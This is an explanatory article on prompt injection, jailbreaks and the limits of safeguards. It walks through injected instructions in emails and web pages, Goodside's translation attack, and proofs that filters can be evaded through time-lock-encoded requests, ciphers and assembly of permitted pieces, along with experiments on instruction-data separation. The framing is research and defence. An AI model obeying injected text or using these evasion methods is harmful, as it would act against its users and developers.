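# Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the failure of rule-based safeguards

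## How a language model reads instructions, and how the two attacks work

Prompt injection and jailbreaking both use text to get a large language model to break its rules. A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next and adding one. Companies use these models to build chat assistants, and agents that act through tools, for example by sending email or running code. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to give help that its makers trained or told it to refuse. Neither attack involves breaking into a computer or requires the attacker to know how to program.

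Developers respond with safeguards, meaning anything they add to prevent a model from being misused or hijacked, including written rules, extra training, filters, detectors and limits in ordinary code. Most safeguards apply a rule based on something the designers know, such as how the system formats its messages, what past attacks looked like, or which signals inside the network accompanied those attacks. Attackers write their text afterwards, and can write something the designers did not foresee. How much protection remains then depends a good deal on the kind of safeguard.

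### One sequence of tokens

Before a language model runs, software turns the whole conversation into one list of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or control marks, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The list has no separate fields like those a mail program keeps for the recipient, subject and message. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used library of model software, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

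Some of the control marks are role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. A model learns what these tags mean in training, and different models use different tags. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that started from the same base model but use quite different tags; either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves out the tag that opens the model's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

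OpenAI (2025) published the whole format, called harmony, for its gpt-oss models. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a model does. Each message starts with a special token (number 200006 in the vocabulary), followed by a header naming the role, a second special token, the content, and a third special token that ends the message. The roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer message contains the developer's standing instructions, which most people call the system prompt. A web page or email that the model has fetched goes in a tool message. When the model calls a tool in the middle of its reasoning, that reasoning also goes back into the sequence.

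OpenAI also ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Models are trained to let more trusted roles override less trusted ones, a rule researchers call an instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed it because models often gave a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from users and strangers. Models learn to follow the ranking, and no separate program checks the tags and removes lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones.

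### An email with a line for the assistant

Suppose a mail assistant uses a format like OpenAI's. In the system prompt, its developer has asked for neutral, two-sentence summaries. The user asks for a summary of the newest email, in which a gardening club tells members that Thursday's meeting has moved to the library and that they should bring seedlings. The email ends with an instruction for any AI assistant handling the message to finish its reply with a limerick about marmalade.

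When the model has to answer, its input is a single sequence. It starts with a system section that gives the model's name and the date. The developer's section follows, with the request for two neutral sentences and a description of the tool that fetches mail. The user's request comes next, followed by the model's own call to the mail tool. A tool section then holds the entire email, with the library, the seedlings and the line about the limerick. The sequence ends with a tag that opens an assistant message.

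The software has correctly put the email under the tool tag. The sender could not change that tag, because carefully written software turns an email into ordinary tokens even if the sender types characters that look like a marker. Any error will come in the tokens the model produces next. The network computes each of them from the whole sequence, which contains two plain-English requests about the reply, one from the user and one from the gardening club's email. If training has taught the model to give tool text no authority, and that training carries over to this case, the user gets two sentences about the meeting, perhaps with a remark that the email also asks assistants for a limerick. Otherwise, the user gets the limerick.

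Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the tool tag as a label for outside content that the model should use but never obey. In their experiments, models often went by how a text sounded instead of by its tag. "Never obey" is also stricter than users want. Someone who tells the assistant to answer the club and do whatever it asks has authorised the seedlings, and arguably the limerick. The same sentence in an email can therefore be an injection for one user and a legitimate instruction for another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, use the term context-dependent tasks for jobs in which the agent has permission to let what it finds determine what it does. They criticise most benchmarks for leaving such tasks out, which makes defences that ignore everything in a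 tool result score better than they should.

Prompt injection can also happen without an attacker. In June 2024 the programmer Simon Willison described a chatbot that somebody had built to answer questions from the documentation for Willison's software. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a gerbil. The search step had retrieved a passage from the release notes that included a sample prompt for playing a witty gerbil, and the model followed it. In *Prompt injection*, a running series of blog posts, Willison (2025) classifies the episode as an accidental injection.

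A gerbil or a limerick does no harm, but the danger grows with what the model can do. In a version of the email example that Willison gave in 2023, the line in the message is an instruction to forward all the user's mail to a stranger and then delete it. The mechanism is the same as in the limerick case, but this assistant has tools for forwarding and deleting mail.

### Who attacks whom

In the first public examples, a user attacked an application. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that when GPT-3 was told to translate a text into French, and the text contained an order to write something else, the model would follow that order instead of translating. It did so even after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against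 GPT-3*. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", and a Twitter user had used the phrase "prompt injection" that same month.

In February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described an attack by someone other than the user. Once a model reads web pages and email, anyone who can write a web page or send an email can put instructions in front of it. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing sidebar that summarised the page. The instructions could also arrive by email, in a snippet that a user copied from the attacker's site and pasted into a chat, or in stages, with a short first instruction to fetch a longer text. Greshake and colleagues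 stressed that the attack takes less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning and almost no knowledge of the model.

| Attack | Who writes the text | Where it enters | Whose instructions it gets around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The user's own message | The developer's |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | A web page, email, file or other material the model reads for its task | The user's, and often the developer's too |
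| Jailbreak | The user | The user's own message | Refusals that the model's maker trained in or the developer wrote down |

The first and last rows overlap. Some refusals come from training and others from instructions in a system prompt, and a user who talks a model out of a refusal based on the system prompt has carried out both a jailbreak and a direct injection. Authors distinguish the two attacks differently. Willison calls an attack an injection only if an application has combined trusted and untrusted text; otherwise, he calls it a jailbreak. The US standards agency NIST listed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison (2024) called a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats both as conflicts of rank: a jailbreak is an attempt to override a system safety instruction with user text, and an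 injection is an attempt to override the user's instructions with text from a tool.

The distinction matters to anyone buying a filter. Willison observes that a detector trained on jailbreaks learns to spot requests for forbidden material. A request in an email to forward the latest sales figures contains nothing forbidden, and is a problem only because it comes from an attacker instead of the user whose office work the assistant is meant to do.

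### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a long-known security flaw in websites. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. A vulnerable site builds a command by pasting what a visitor typed between quotation marks, for example as the name of a user to look up. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the name ends early and the database treats the rest of the entry as a command, which might delete the whole table.

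Programmers can prevent this attack with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the visitor's entry separately. The database then treats the entry as a name, whatever it contains. The programmer doesn't need a list of known attacks, and the defence works even if the visitor knows exactly how the site works. It protects only the software that uses it, and in March 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA were still urging software makers to adopt it.

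In 2022 Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one parameter for the instructions and another for the data. A GPT-3 model for editing text already accepted the two separately, but it still followed instructions in the data. By April 2023 he thought the idea would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on current architectures. Even if a developer fills in two fields, the software joins them into one token stream before passing them to the model.

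*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the comparison between the two attacks misleads security staff into expecting a similar fix. A database distinguishes commands from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they can only make the trick less likely to work on a language model and limit its effects. A language model may therefore be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

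David C says only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection. Models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but they might still learn one well enough for practical purposes, and some researchers have tried to make that easier. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a design by Wu and colleagues that adds a learned signal to every token, showing whether the token came from the system, the user or the data. An email would then be labelled throughout, not only at its edges. But the network still has to learn what to do with the signal, so the design falls short of a parameterised query, where the separation does not depend on learning.

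### Where a safeguard can sit

In the mail example there are five places to put a safeguard, and the rule takes something different for granted in each.

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt. The developer adds a sentence telling the model to ignore instructions in emails, or puts marks around the email to show where it starts and stops. A prompt-writing course from DeepLearning.AI and OpenAI taught the second method, using a text that asked for a poem about pandas as its example. Willison called the lesson very misleading. The rule depends on the model giving the developer's sentence more weight than the attacker's, although both are text in the same sequence. Goodside's failed warning is an early case in which it did not. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* cites broader evidence from a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which stating the hierarchy in the prompt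 brought little benefit. The NCSC advises that marking outside text can make an injection harder, but that developers should not expect it to do more.

Next, the model's maker trains it on many conflicts between roles, rewarding the right resolution, or trains it to refuse certain requests. This assumes that the role of each piece of text and the form of future conflicts are known. Ye and colleagues point out that a trained model may ignore the line in the email for either of two reasons. It may have registered that the line came from a tool, in which case new wording should make no difference. Or the line may resemble attacks from its training, in which case new wording might succeed. A test with familiar attacks gives the same score either way. Good behaviour in one kind of conflict also does not guarantee good behaviour in another. McCauley and colleagues tested 37 model variants on 2,336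 scenarios and found that strong obedience to the system over the user did not predict resistance to instructions in tool results, according to the summary of their benchmark in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026).

A text filter checks the text entering the model, or the text the model sends to the user, and blocks what looks like an attack. It relies on its makers knowing what attacks look like. The crudest filters block fixed phrases, and the NCSC objects that an attacker can rephrase without limit. Filters that are themselves models generalise further, but from examples that people had to collect.

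The fourth place is inside the network. As a model processes tokens, it computes large sets of numbers called activations and uses a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier tokens against each other. An internal-state detector reads these numbers and raises an alarm when they resemble those from earlier attacks. Wang and colleagues describe injections as drawing attention away from the system prompt and towards the attacker's text, and a detector could check for that shift. This approach assumes that the signal accompanies injections in general, including ones not used to build the detector.

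Finally, a developer can leave the model as it is and restrict what its output can set in motion. If the summarising assistant has no tool for sending mail, no email can make it send any. An example about output formats in OpenAI's harmony manual shows how this differs from a rule in the prompt. Describing a format in the prompt only influences the model, and guaranteeing it takes code that rules out every token that would break it. David C wants designers to put most of their effort into restrictions of this kind. He passes on a policy from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that, while a model handles text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. Rules enforced in code do not have to recognise an attack, but they also depend on prior knowledge, in this case of which actions the task will need and which sources deserve trust. This makes them hard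 to apply to context-dependent tasks, where nobody can list the necessary actions before the model has read the email.

### What the attacker knows, and how to test for it

A white-box attack uses the model's weights, gradients or internal states. Gradients show how small changes to the input would change the output, so a program can use them to search for an effective string of tokens, which may look like gibberish to a human reader. A black-box attack only sends inputs and looks at outputs, sometimes including the probabilities the model assigned to them. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 28 work under black-box conditions and nine assume white-box access. Some of the nine use output scores or poisoned training data, so the number that need weights or gradients is probably smaller. These counts do not show which attacks succeed more often.

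Tests of safeguards divide in a similar way. A static test runs the safeguard against a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive attack changes in response to how the safeguard behaves or is known to work. A filter that blocks emails containing the words "AI assistant" would score perfectly against a hundred stored emails with that phrase, but an attacker who sees the first email blocked can write "whoever is summarising this" in the second. According to Wang and colleagues, 14 of the 37 attack papers use automated search to find their wording, while defences and benchmarks still mostly use handwritten templates.

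The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The choice matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same failed email again may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100 attempts. Willison has this sort of attacker in mind when he calls 99% a failing grade in security.

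Cryptographers have long considered how much a test should assume the attacker knows. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. More generally, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a defence should withstand someone who knows its design. Ciphers can do this because all the secrecy is in a key, which the owner can change after a leak. Most safeguards for language models have no key, and their designs do leak. In September 2022, users got a Twitter bot that promoted remote work to reveal its instructions within days of its launch. For a fair test by Kerckhoffs's standard, the attacker should have the list of phrases blocked by the filter in the last example, or know that the mail assistant has no sending tool. The list would make the attacker's next email easier to write, but knowing about the missing tool would not help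 anyone get mail sent.

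## Proofs about the limits of filters and of separating instructions from data

Unlike testing, a proof can cover every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of, but it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Since 2023 several groups have published proofs that particular kinds of safeguard cannot be perfect. These proofs rest on quite different assumptions, some of which fit real systems poorly.

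### A wrapper that rewrites prompts

A wrapper is a program that receives each prompt before the model does and may rewrite it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no wrapper can simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), preserve utility (safe prompts pass through unchanged) and be complete (every prompt ends up safe).

In the proof, prompts are points in a space, and each prompt x has a risk score f(x) that measures how badly the model behaves when it receives x. The score must vary continuously too. Prompts with a score below a threshold τ are safe, and those above it are unsafe. The wrapper is a function D from prompts to prompts. It preserves utility if D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ, and it is complete if f(D(x)) < τ for every x. The space must be connected, meaning all in one piece, and must contain both safe and unsafe prompts.

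As a simple example of the argument, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the risk of each is the number itself, so that f(x) = x, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper D must leave safe prompts unchanged, so D(0.4) = 0.4, D(0.49) = 0.49, D(0.499) = 0.499 and so on. These values approach 0.5, and D is continuous and cannot jump there, so D(0.5) = 0.5. The prompt 0.5 therefore reaches the model unchanged, with a risk of 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete.

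The general proof has the same steps. If the space is Hausdorff, a mild technical condition, the points that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged form a closed set, meaning one that includes the limit of every convergent sequence inside it. If the space is also connected, the safe prompts do not form a closed set, because some sequences of safe prompts have a limit just outside the safe region, where the risk is exactly τ. A wrapper that leaves all the safe prompts unchanged must also leave those limits unchanged.

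On the line, this limit has little practical effect. Consider a wrapper that leaves x unchanged up to 0.5 and replaces it with 1 − x above that, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. It is continuous, preserves every safe prompt, and fails only at 0.5, where the risk equals the threshold. A designer can make that failure unimportant by setting the threshold slightly below the level of risk that causes concern. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the theorem is true but harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, and they advise designers to choose the threshold accordingly.

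They also prove two stronger results. Suppose that moving a prompt by a distance d changes its risk by at most L × d and its rewrite by at most K × d. Then a prompt at distance d from the unchanged boundary point can end up at most L × K × d below the threshold. In the example, L and K are both 1, and 0.6 ends up at 0.4, the lowest value the bound allows. The wrapper can therefore provide only a thin margin close to the boundary. The second result shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but it assumes that the risk rises in some direction more than K + 1 times as fast as it changes along the wrapper's moves. The region is empty on a line, because a line has only one direction.

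Bhatt and colleagues checked this last theorem on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour, a grid with 82 filled cells that sorted prompts by how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. Their continuous wrapper, which moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which risk fell, left 68 cells unsafe, including all three for which the theorem predicted failure. They also tested a discontinuous wrapper, to which the theorem did not apply. It could move prompts up to eight cells to reach a safe one, and it left no cells unsafe.

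### Refusing instead of rewriting

The same workaround applies when prompts are points on a line. A filter can leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and replace all others with the prompt 0, which stands for a harmless stock request. This filter preserves utility and is complete, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues use it to show why the theorem needs continuity.

Many real filters score a prompt and refuse it if the score is above a cut-off. The paper's introduction lists input classifiers among the defences with the structure it studies, but its statement of scope excludes classifiers that refuse prompts. It also excludes blocklists, output filters, human review, safety training and changes to the model's architecture. The paper therefore covers only a single program that smoothly rewrites prompts, and few developers rely on such a program alone.

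A further difficulty is that text is discrete. There is no prompt halfway between two prompts that differ by one token, so a space of actual texts is not connected. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of observed scores, and that the theorem holds for that surface. But the boundary point may fall between the observations, where there is no text to send.

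They also prove a version for finite sets, which needs no geometry. If a wrapper D leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe, it must give two different prompts the same result. It turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt D(u), and it leaves D(u) unchanged because D(u) is already safe, so both end up as D(u). The proof is correct, but a refusal gives different prompts the same result on purpose. A developer who wants a record of attacks has to make it before the wrapper runs, because afterwards an attack may look the same as an innocent request.

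Bhatt and colleagues verified the theory in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so the deductions are sound, but Lean cannot check whether a given product's wrapper is continuous. The theorem also does not address how a filter determines a prompt's risk. In the example of the line, the risk is the prompt itself, but the risk of a real prompt depends on what the model will do, which a filter has to predict from the text.

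### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Filters usually have far less computing power than the models behind them, because running a filter adds delay and expense. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can exploit this gap. For some language models, the attacker can write harmful prompts that any much faster filter can tell from innocent ones at most slightly better than by guessing. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

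In the puzzle that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two primes. With n = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Subtracting 1 from each prime and multiplying gives 6 × 10 = 60, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use an n too large for anyone to factor. Without the factors, cryptographers know of no way to avoid doing the squarings one after another, even with many computers.

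The attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together form a string of bits that looks random. The attacker then runs a small language model that imitates innocent users. Such a model normally uses random numbers to pick each word according to its probability, but the attacker uses the string of bits instead. If "Could" and "Can" are equally likely first words, for example, the first bit determines which one the model writes. The result might be a question about tomato seedlings, worded like the small model's usual output.

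The guarded model reverses these steps. It recovers the bits that produced those words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the bits from random ones, so if it allows ordinary questions about seedlings, it also allows this one.

No known commercial model has such a mode. Ball, Gluch and colleagues built it into their hypothetical model and concede that the behaviour may be contrived. In the conference version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that a filter imposed from outside should work for any model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against a regulator putting a standard filter around models it cannot inspect. It is weaker for a company guarding its own model, because the company needs a filter for that model only and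 can train the model not to act on hidden requests. Still, real models decode simple ciphers when users ask, and in the group's small experiment, encoding jailbreaks generally helped them get past two existing filters.

The authors conclude that auditors need access to a model's weights. Access would help an auditor discover the special mode, but it would not help a fast filter sort the prompts, because the formal theorem limits every filter below a certain running time, whatever information the filter has. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even much slower filters fail, but this requires a model that cooperates with the attacker, as it might if someone had tampered with its training.

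A filter can also check the model's answer. Ball and colleagues note that such a filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about output filters covers harm that takes far more computation to judge than the filter can do. In that case, a filter can fail even if it is more powerful than the model. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

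The theorem about prompt filters does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that somebody would have to make sure such a filter was safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. A developer could still have reason to keep both, because a filter that can only answer yes or no has fewer ways to do damage than an agent with tools.

### Disguised answers and permitted pieces

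Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, study censorship, which they define as any method that passes permitted texts and replaces the rest with something permitted, such as a refusal. They start from Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program, however much computing power it has, can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. A filter meant to stop a model from writing badly behaved programs would have to make this decision. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, though, and they acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real models, whose inputs and outputs have limited length.

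Their next argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a filter has to keep marmalade recipes from a user. The user asks the model to move every letter one place along the alphabet, so "marmalade" becomes "nbsnbmbef". The filter could check for that code, but the user may have chosen another. For any innocent text there is some code in which it stands for a recipe. If the filter has to block everything that could be a recipe in a code the user might know, it has to block all text.

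The proof allows any code, which gives the attacker more freedom than is realistic. Only someone who already has the recipe can set up a code that turns it into "bring seedlings on Thursday". Practical codes have to work on texts the user has not seen, and their output often looks odd. The instruction to use the code also has to appear somewhere. The first version of *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) states that the result does not cover filters that examine the request and the answer together.

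The paper's last argument holds even for a filter that judges every text correctly. For example, a homework assistant might be forbidden to write book reports. In four separate chats, a pupil asks it for a plot summary, a description of the main character, a good opening sentence and some thoughts on the ending. Each answer is permitted, and the pupil joins them into a report. In the paper's notation, the forbidden text is w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are the permitted pieces and S is the method of combining them. The filter checks each piece without access to the others or to S.

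In the extreme case, the method works on a model that can only say yes or no. The user asks whether the first bit of the forbidden answer is a 1, then the second bit, and so on. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character answer takes 8,000 questions. The model has to work out the same answer every time without mistakes, and an input filter has to let all of these very unusual questions through.

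The risk of a user assembling forbidden output from permitted pieces depends on how much the user already knows. A model allowed to output single letters can spell out any secret, but only for someone who already knows which letters to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues say that the risk needs judging case by case. It is greatest when the pieces are hard to produce and easy to combine. If the model's outputs go to a tool, the tool may combine them. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures, such as monitoring users and controlling access to tools and data. These measures suit cases where the harm is a single identifiable act, such as sending mail to a stranger.

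### Behaviour that training makes rare

A model with no unwanted behaviour would need no filter, but safety training usually makes such behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, for any behaviour with a probability above zero, some prompt will bring it out.

They describe the model's output as a mixture of text from two sources, an ill-behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the remaining weight: P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. The prompt changes these weights, just as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose a model has one chance in a million of answering in limericks, and each line of verse in the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the limerick source as from the prose source. After six lines the odds are about even,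 and after eight they are a hundred to one in favour of a limerick.

In general, a prompt of (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β sentences is long enough. Here ε is how far the model's average behaviour may still be from that of the ill-behaved source, and β measures how different the two sources are, so each sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β. Since α appears only inside a logarithm, further training has a modest effect on the length required. If limericks were a thousand times rarer, the attacker in the example would need three more lines. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour also only delays the attack, roughly in proportion to its length.

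Nobody can extract the ill-behaved source from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues made a substitute by training a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from 2023, to be disagreeable. They then fed the copy's sentences to the original, which also became disagreeable after about three sentences. A default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

Treating the model as a mixture requires little, because any distribution of texts can be divided into two parts. The stronger assumption is that β stays above some fixed level however long the prompt becomes, so that every additional bad sentence keeps shifting the odds towards the ill-behaved source. Training can weaken this effect if the model learns from many examples in which provocation leads to a good answer, because provocation is then also typical of the well-behaved source. The theorem also covers only how the next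 sentence scores for behaviour, and a rude sentence is easier to obtain than a long, accurate answer to a forbidden question. Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length could protect a well-trained model. They also recommend methods that control the model's internal state while it runs, which their proof does not cover.

### Instructions and data in shared embeddings

None of these proofs depends on who wrote the text, although authorship decides whether it is a prompt injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) addresses authorship directly. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The word "bring" gets the same numbers whether it comes from the developer or from the gardening club's email.

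The argument has three parts. First, if instructions and data produce overlapping sets of internal numbers, the source cannot always be inferred from those numbers. The best possible guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. At a distance of 0.8, one guess in ten is wrong. Second, untrusted text has to influence the part of the network that makes decisions, since a model that ignored an email could not summarise it. Third, the same meaning can be worded or encoded in unlimited ways, but training includes only finitely many of them, and good behaviour on those does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

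Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared network can guarantee what they call semantic-faithful control. This means that decisions to refuse, call a tool or write to memory may depend on what untrusted text means but never on how the sender wrote it.

The proof goes from "cannot guarantee" the condition to saying that the condition fails, but a model can meet the condition without a guarantee. For example, a model that declines every tool call meets the condition for tool calls perfectly, although all its embeddings are shared. Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to injection. An assistant that forwarded the user's mail whenever any email asked it to, in whatever wording, would satisfy the condition but be useless as a safeguard.

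In real models, system prompts and user messages clearly share embeddings at the input. Across three tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in a collection of user messages. But models make their decisions in later layers, after each token's representation has taken in information from the surrounding text, including the role tags. Pant and colleagues assume an overlap in those layers too, and their evidence is weak. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the distance between the internal states for system prompts and those for user messages. It rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer measured. They interpret this as substantial overlap throughout, but two sets of points can be close together without overlapping. The texts also differed in subject and style, so the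 distances do not isolate the effect of the source.

They then tried five well-known injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models refused all five, and the attacks changed only the length and wording of the replies. This confirms that untrusted text affects the output, as it must in any model that reads it, but none of the attacks led to a forbidden decision.

The paper exempts systems that process instructions and data in separate networks, block attention between them, or leave decisions about tools to an outside program. It compares prompt injection with buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as code. Engineers needed about three decades and several layers of defence to contain buffer overflows.

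### What each proof excludes and what it leaves possible

These results are not equally general. The trilemma applies to every continuous wrapper on a connected space of prompts. The time-lock proof shows that some model exists that fast filters cannot protect, but leaves open whether any model in use is like it. The argument about embeddings only rules out a guarantee. None of them gives an attack success rate, so a safeguard they apply to might fail once in a billion prompts or far more often.

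| Proof | What it excludes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Defense trilemma | A continuous rewriter that preserves safe prompts and brings every prompt below the threshold | Filters that refuse; rewriters with a threshold at which behaviour is still harmless |
| Time-lock puzzles | A fast prompt filter that protects every possible model | Filters about as powerful as the model; fast filters for models that do not act on hidden requests |
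| Disguised answers | Judging an answer by its meaning when the user may know any code | Checking request and answer together; allowing only answers approved in advance |
| Permitted pieces | Preventing a forbidden result by judging each exchange alone, if the user can combine the pieces | Monitoring across conversations; limits on particular actions |
| Rare behaviour | Relying on low probability while bad text in the prompt keeps shifting the odds | Removing the behaviour; limiting prompt length; training that weakens the shift |
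| Shared embeddings | A guarantee, from finite training alone, that wording never affects decisions | Models that resist injections in practice; decisions made outside the shared network |

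## Experiments on why models obey the wrong text

If the mail assistant answers the gardening club with a limerick, the model may have mistaken a line in the email for an instruction from the user. Or it may have identified the source correctly but given the line more authority than its training was meant to allow. Both errors produce the same limerick. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by moving an instruction around and watching the output, and by reading the network's activations.

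### Moving an instruction from one place to another

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) treat a model as a function g with two inputs, the instructions s and the data d. They add a stray request x to one input or the other, and define the model's separation score as the average difference between the outputs g(s, x + d) and g(s + x, d). A model that joined its two inputs into one would score zero.

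The practical test uses stray requests with one-word answers that are very unlikely to appear unless the model has answered the request. In one item, the model has to judge the mood of a sentence about a product launch, and the stray request asks what a group of crows is called. The answer is "murder". Each request is tested twice, once among the instructions and once in the data. Among the items where the answer appears when the request is in the instructions, the score is the share where it does not appear when the request is in the data. If the answer appears for 80 items when the request is in the instructions, and for 60 of those when it is in the data, the score is 20/80, or 25%.

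On 9,160 items, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13% and 73%. GPT-4 scored 21%, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 57%, perhaps because a more capable model can do its task and answer the stray question as well. The low scores are partly due to the set-up, which put the data in the user's message, and a chat model has good reason to answer a question from its user. GPT-4 reached 95% with a prompt that explained which block was data, although GPT-4 had also helped write the items. Extra training raised the seven open models' average to 96%, but they then carried out only 50% of the requests that were among their instructions, down from 68%.

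In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when the system message and the user make conflicting demands. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences in a blog post about Japan, while the user asks for fewer than five. They combined 100 tasks with six such conflicts and tested each conflict both ways, swapping which demand was in the system message. Given one demand alone, six models from 2024 met it 75% to 91% of the time. When the demands conflicted, the models met only the system message's demand in an average of 10% (Qwen 2.5 7B) to 46% (GPT-4o mini) of replies.

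The models' own habits often mattered more than the role. For example, all six preferred lower case to capitals. They did much better when the prompt numbered the two demands and stated which took priority. Llama 3.1 8B went from 7% to 52%. For every model, stating the priority in the user's message worked better than, or nearly as well as, stating it in the system message. So the models could rank instructions to some extent when the prompt stated the priority, but the system role alone had little effect.

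Besides having a different tag, a system prompt also comes before the user's message and usually reads like a policy. *Position, Role or Label?* varied these features separately, with the wording fixed, in 14 open-weight models and nearly 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, the figure was 23% to 63%. The Qwen 3 models followed a policy at the start of the system message in 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow a ranking of roles, did so in 63% and 76% of conflicts, or 35% and 51% if replies in which they took no action are counted. Training can evidently make a model give weight to role tags, but in other models the order of the lines often matters more.

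### Reading the role inside the network

When a model obeys the wrong text, its behaviour cannot show whether it also misjudged where that text came from. Ye and colleagues tried to find out with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply each of a token's activations by a learned weight, add up the results and turn the totals into probabilities.

Ye and colleagues trained their probes on 250 passages of ordinary web text, each placed inside five different sets of tags: system, user, tool, the model's reply, and the reasoning that many models write before replying. The five copies have the same words, so the probe can tell them apart only by how the tags change the activations. Real chats would be unsuitable because the user's tags always surround text that sounds like a user, so the probe could learn the style and ignore the tags. For a token with activations h, the probe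 gives a probability for each role. The paper calls P(reasoning | h) the token's "CoTness", after "chain of thought", the usual name for such reasoning.

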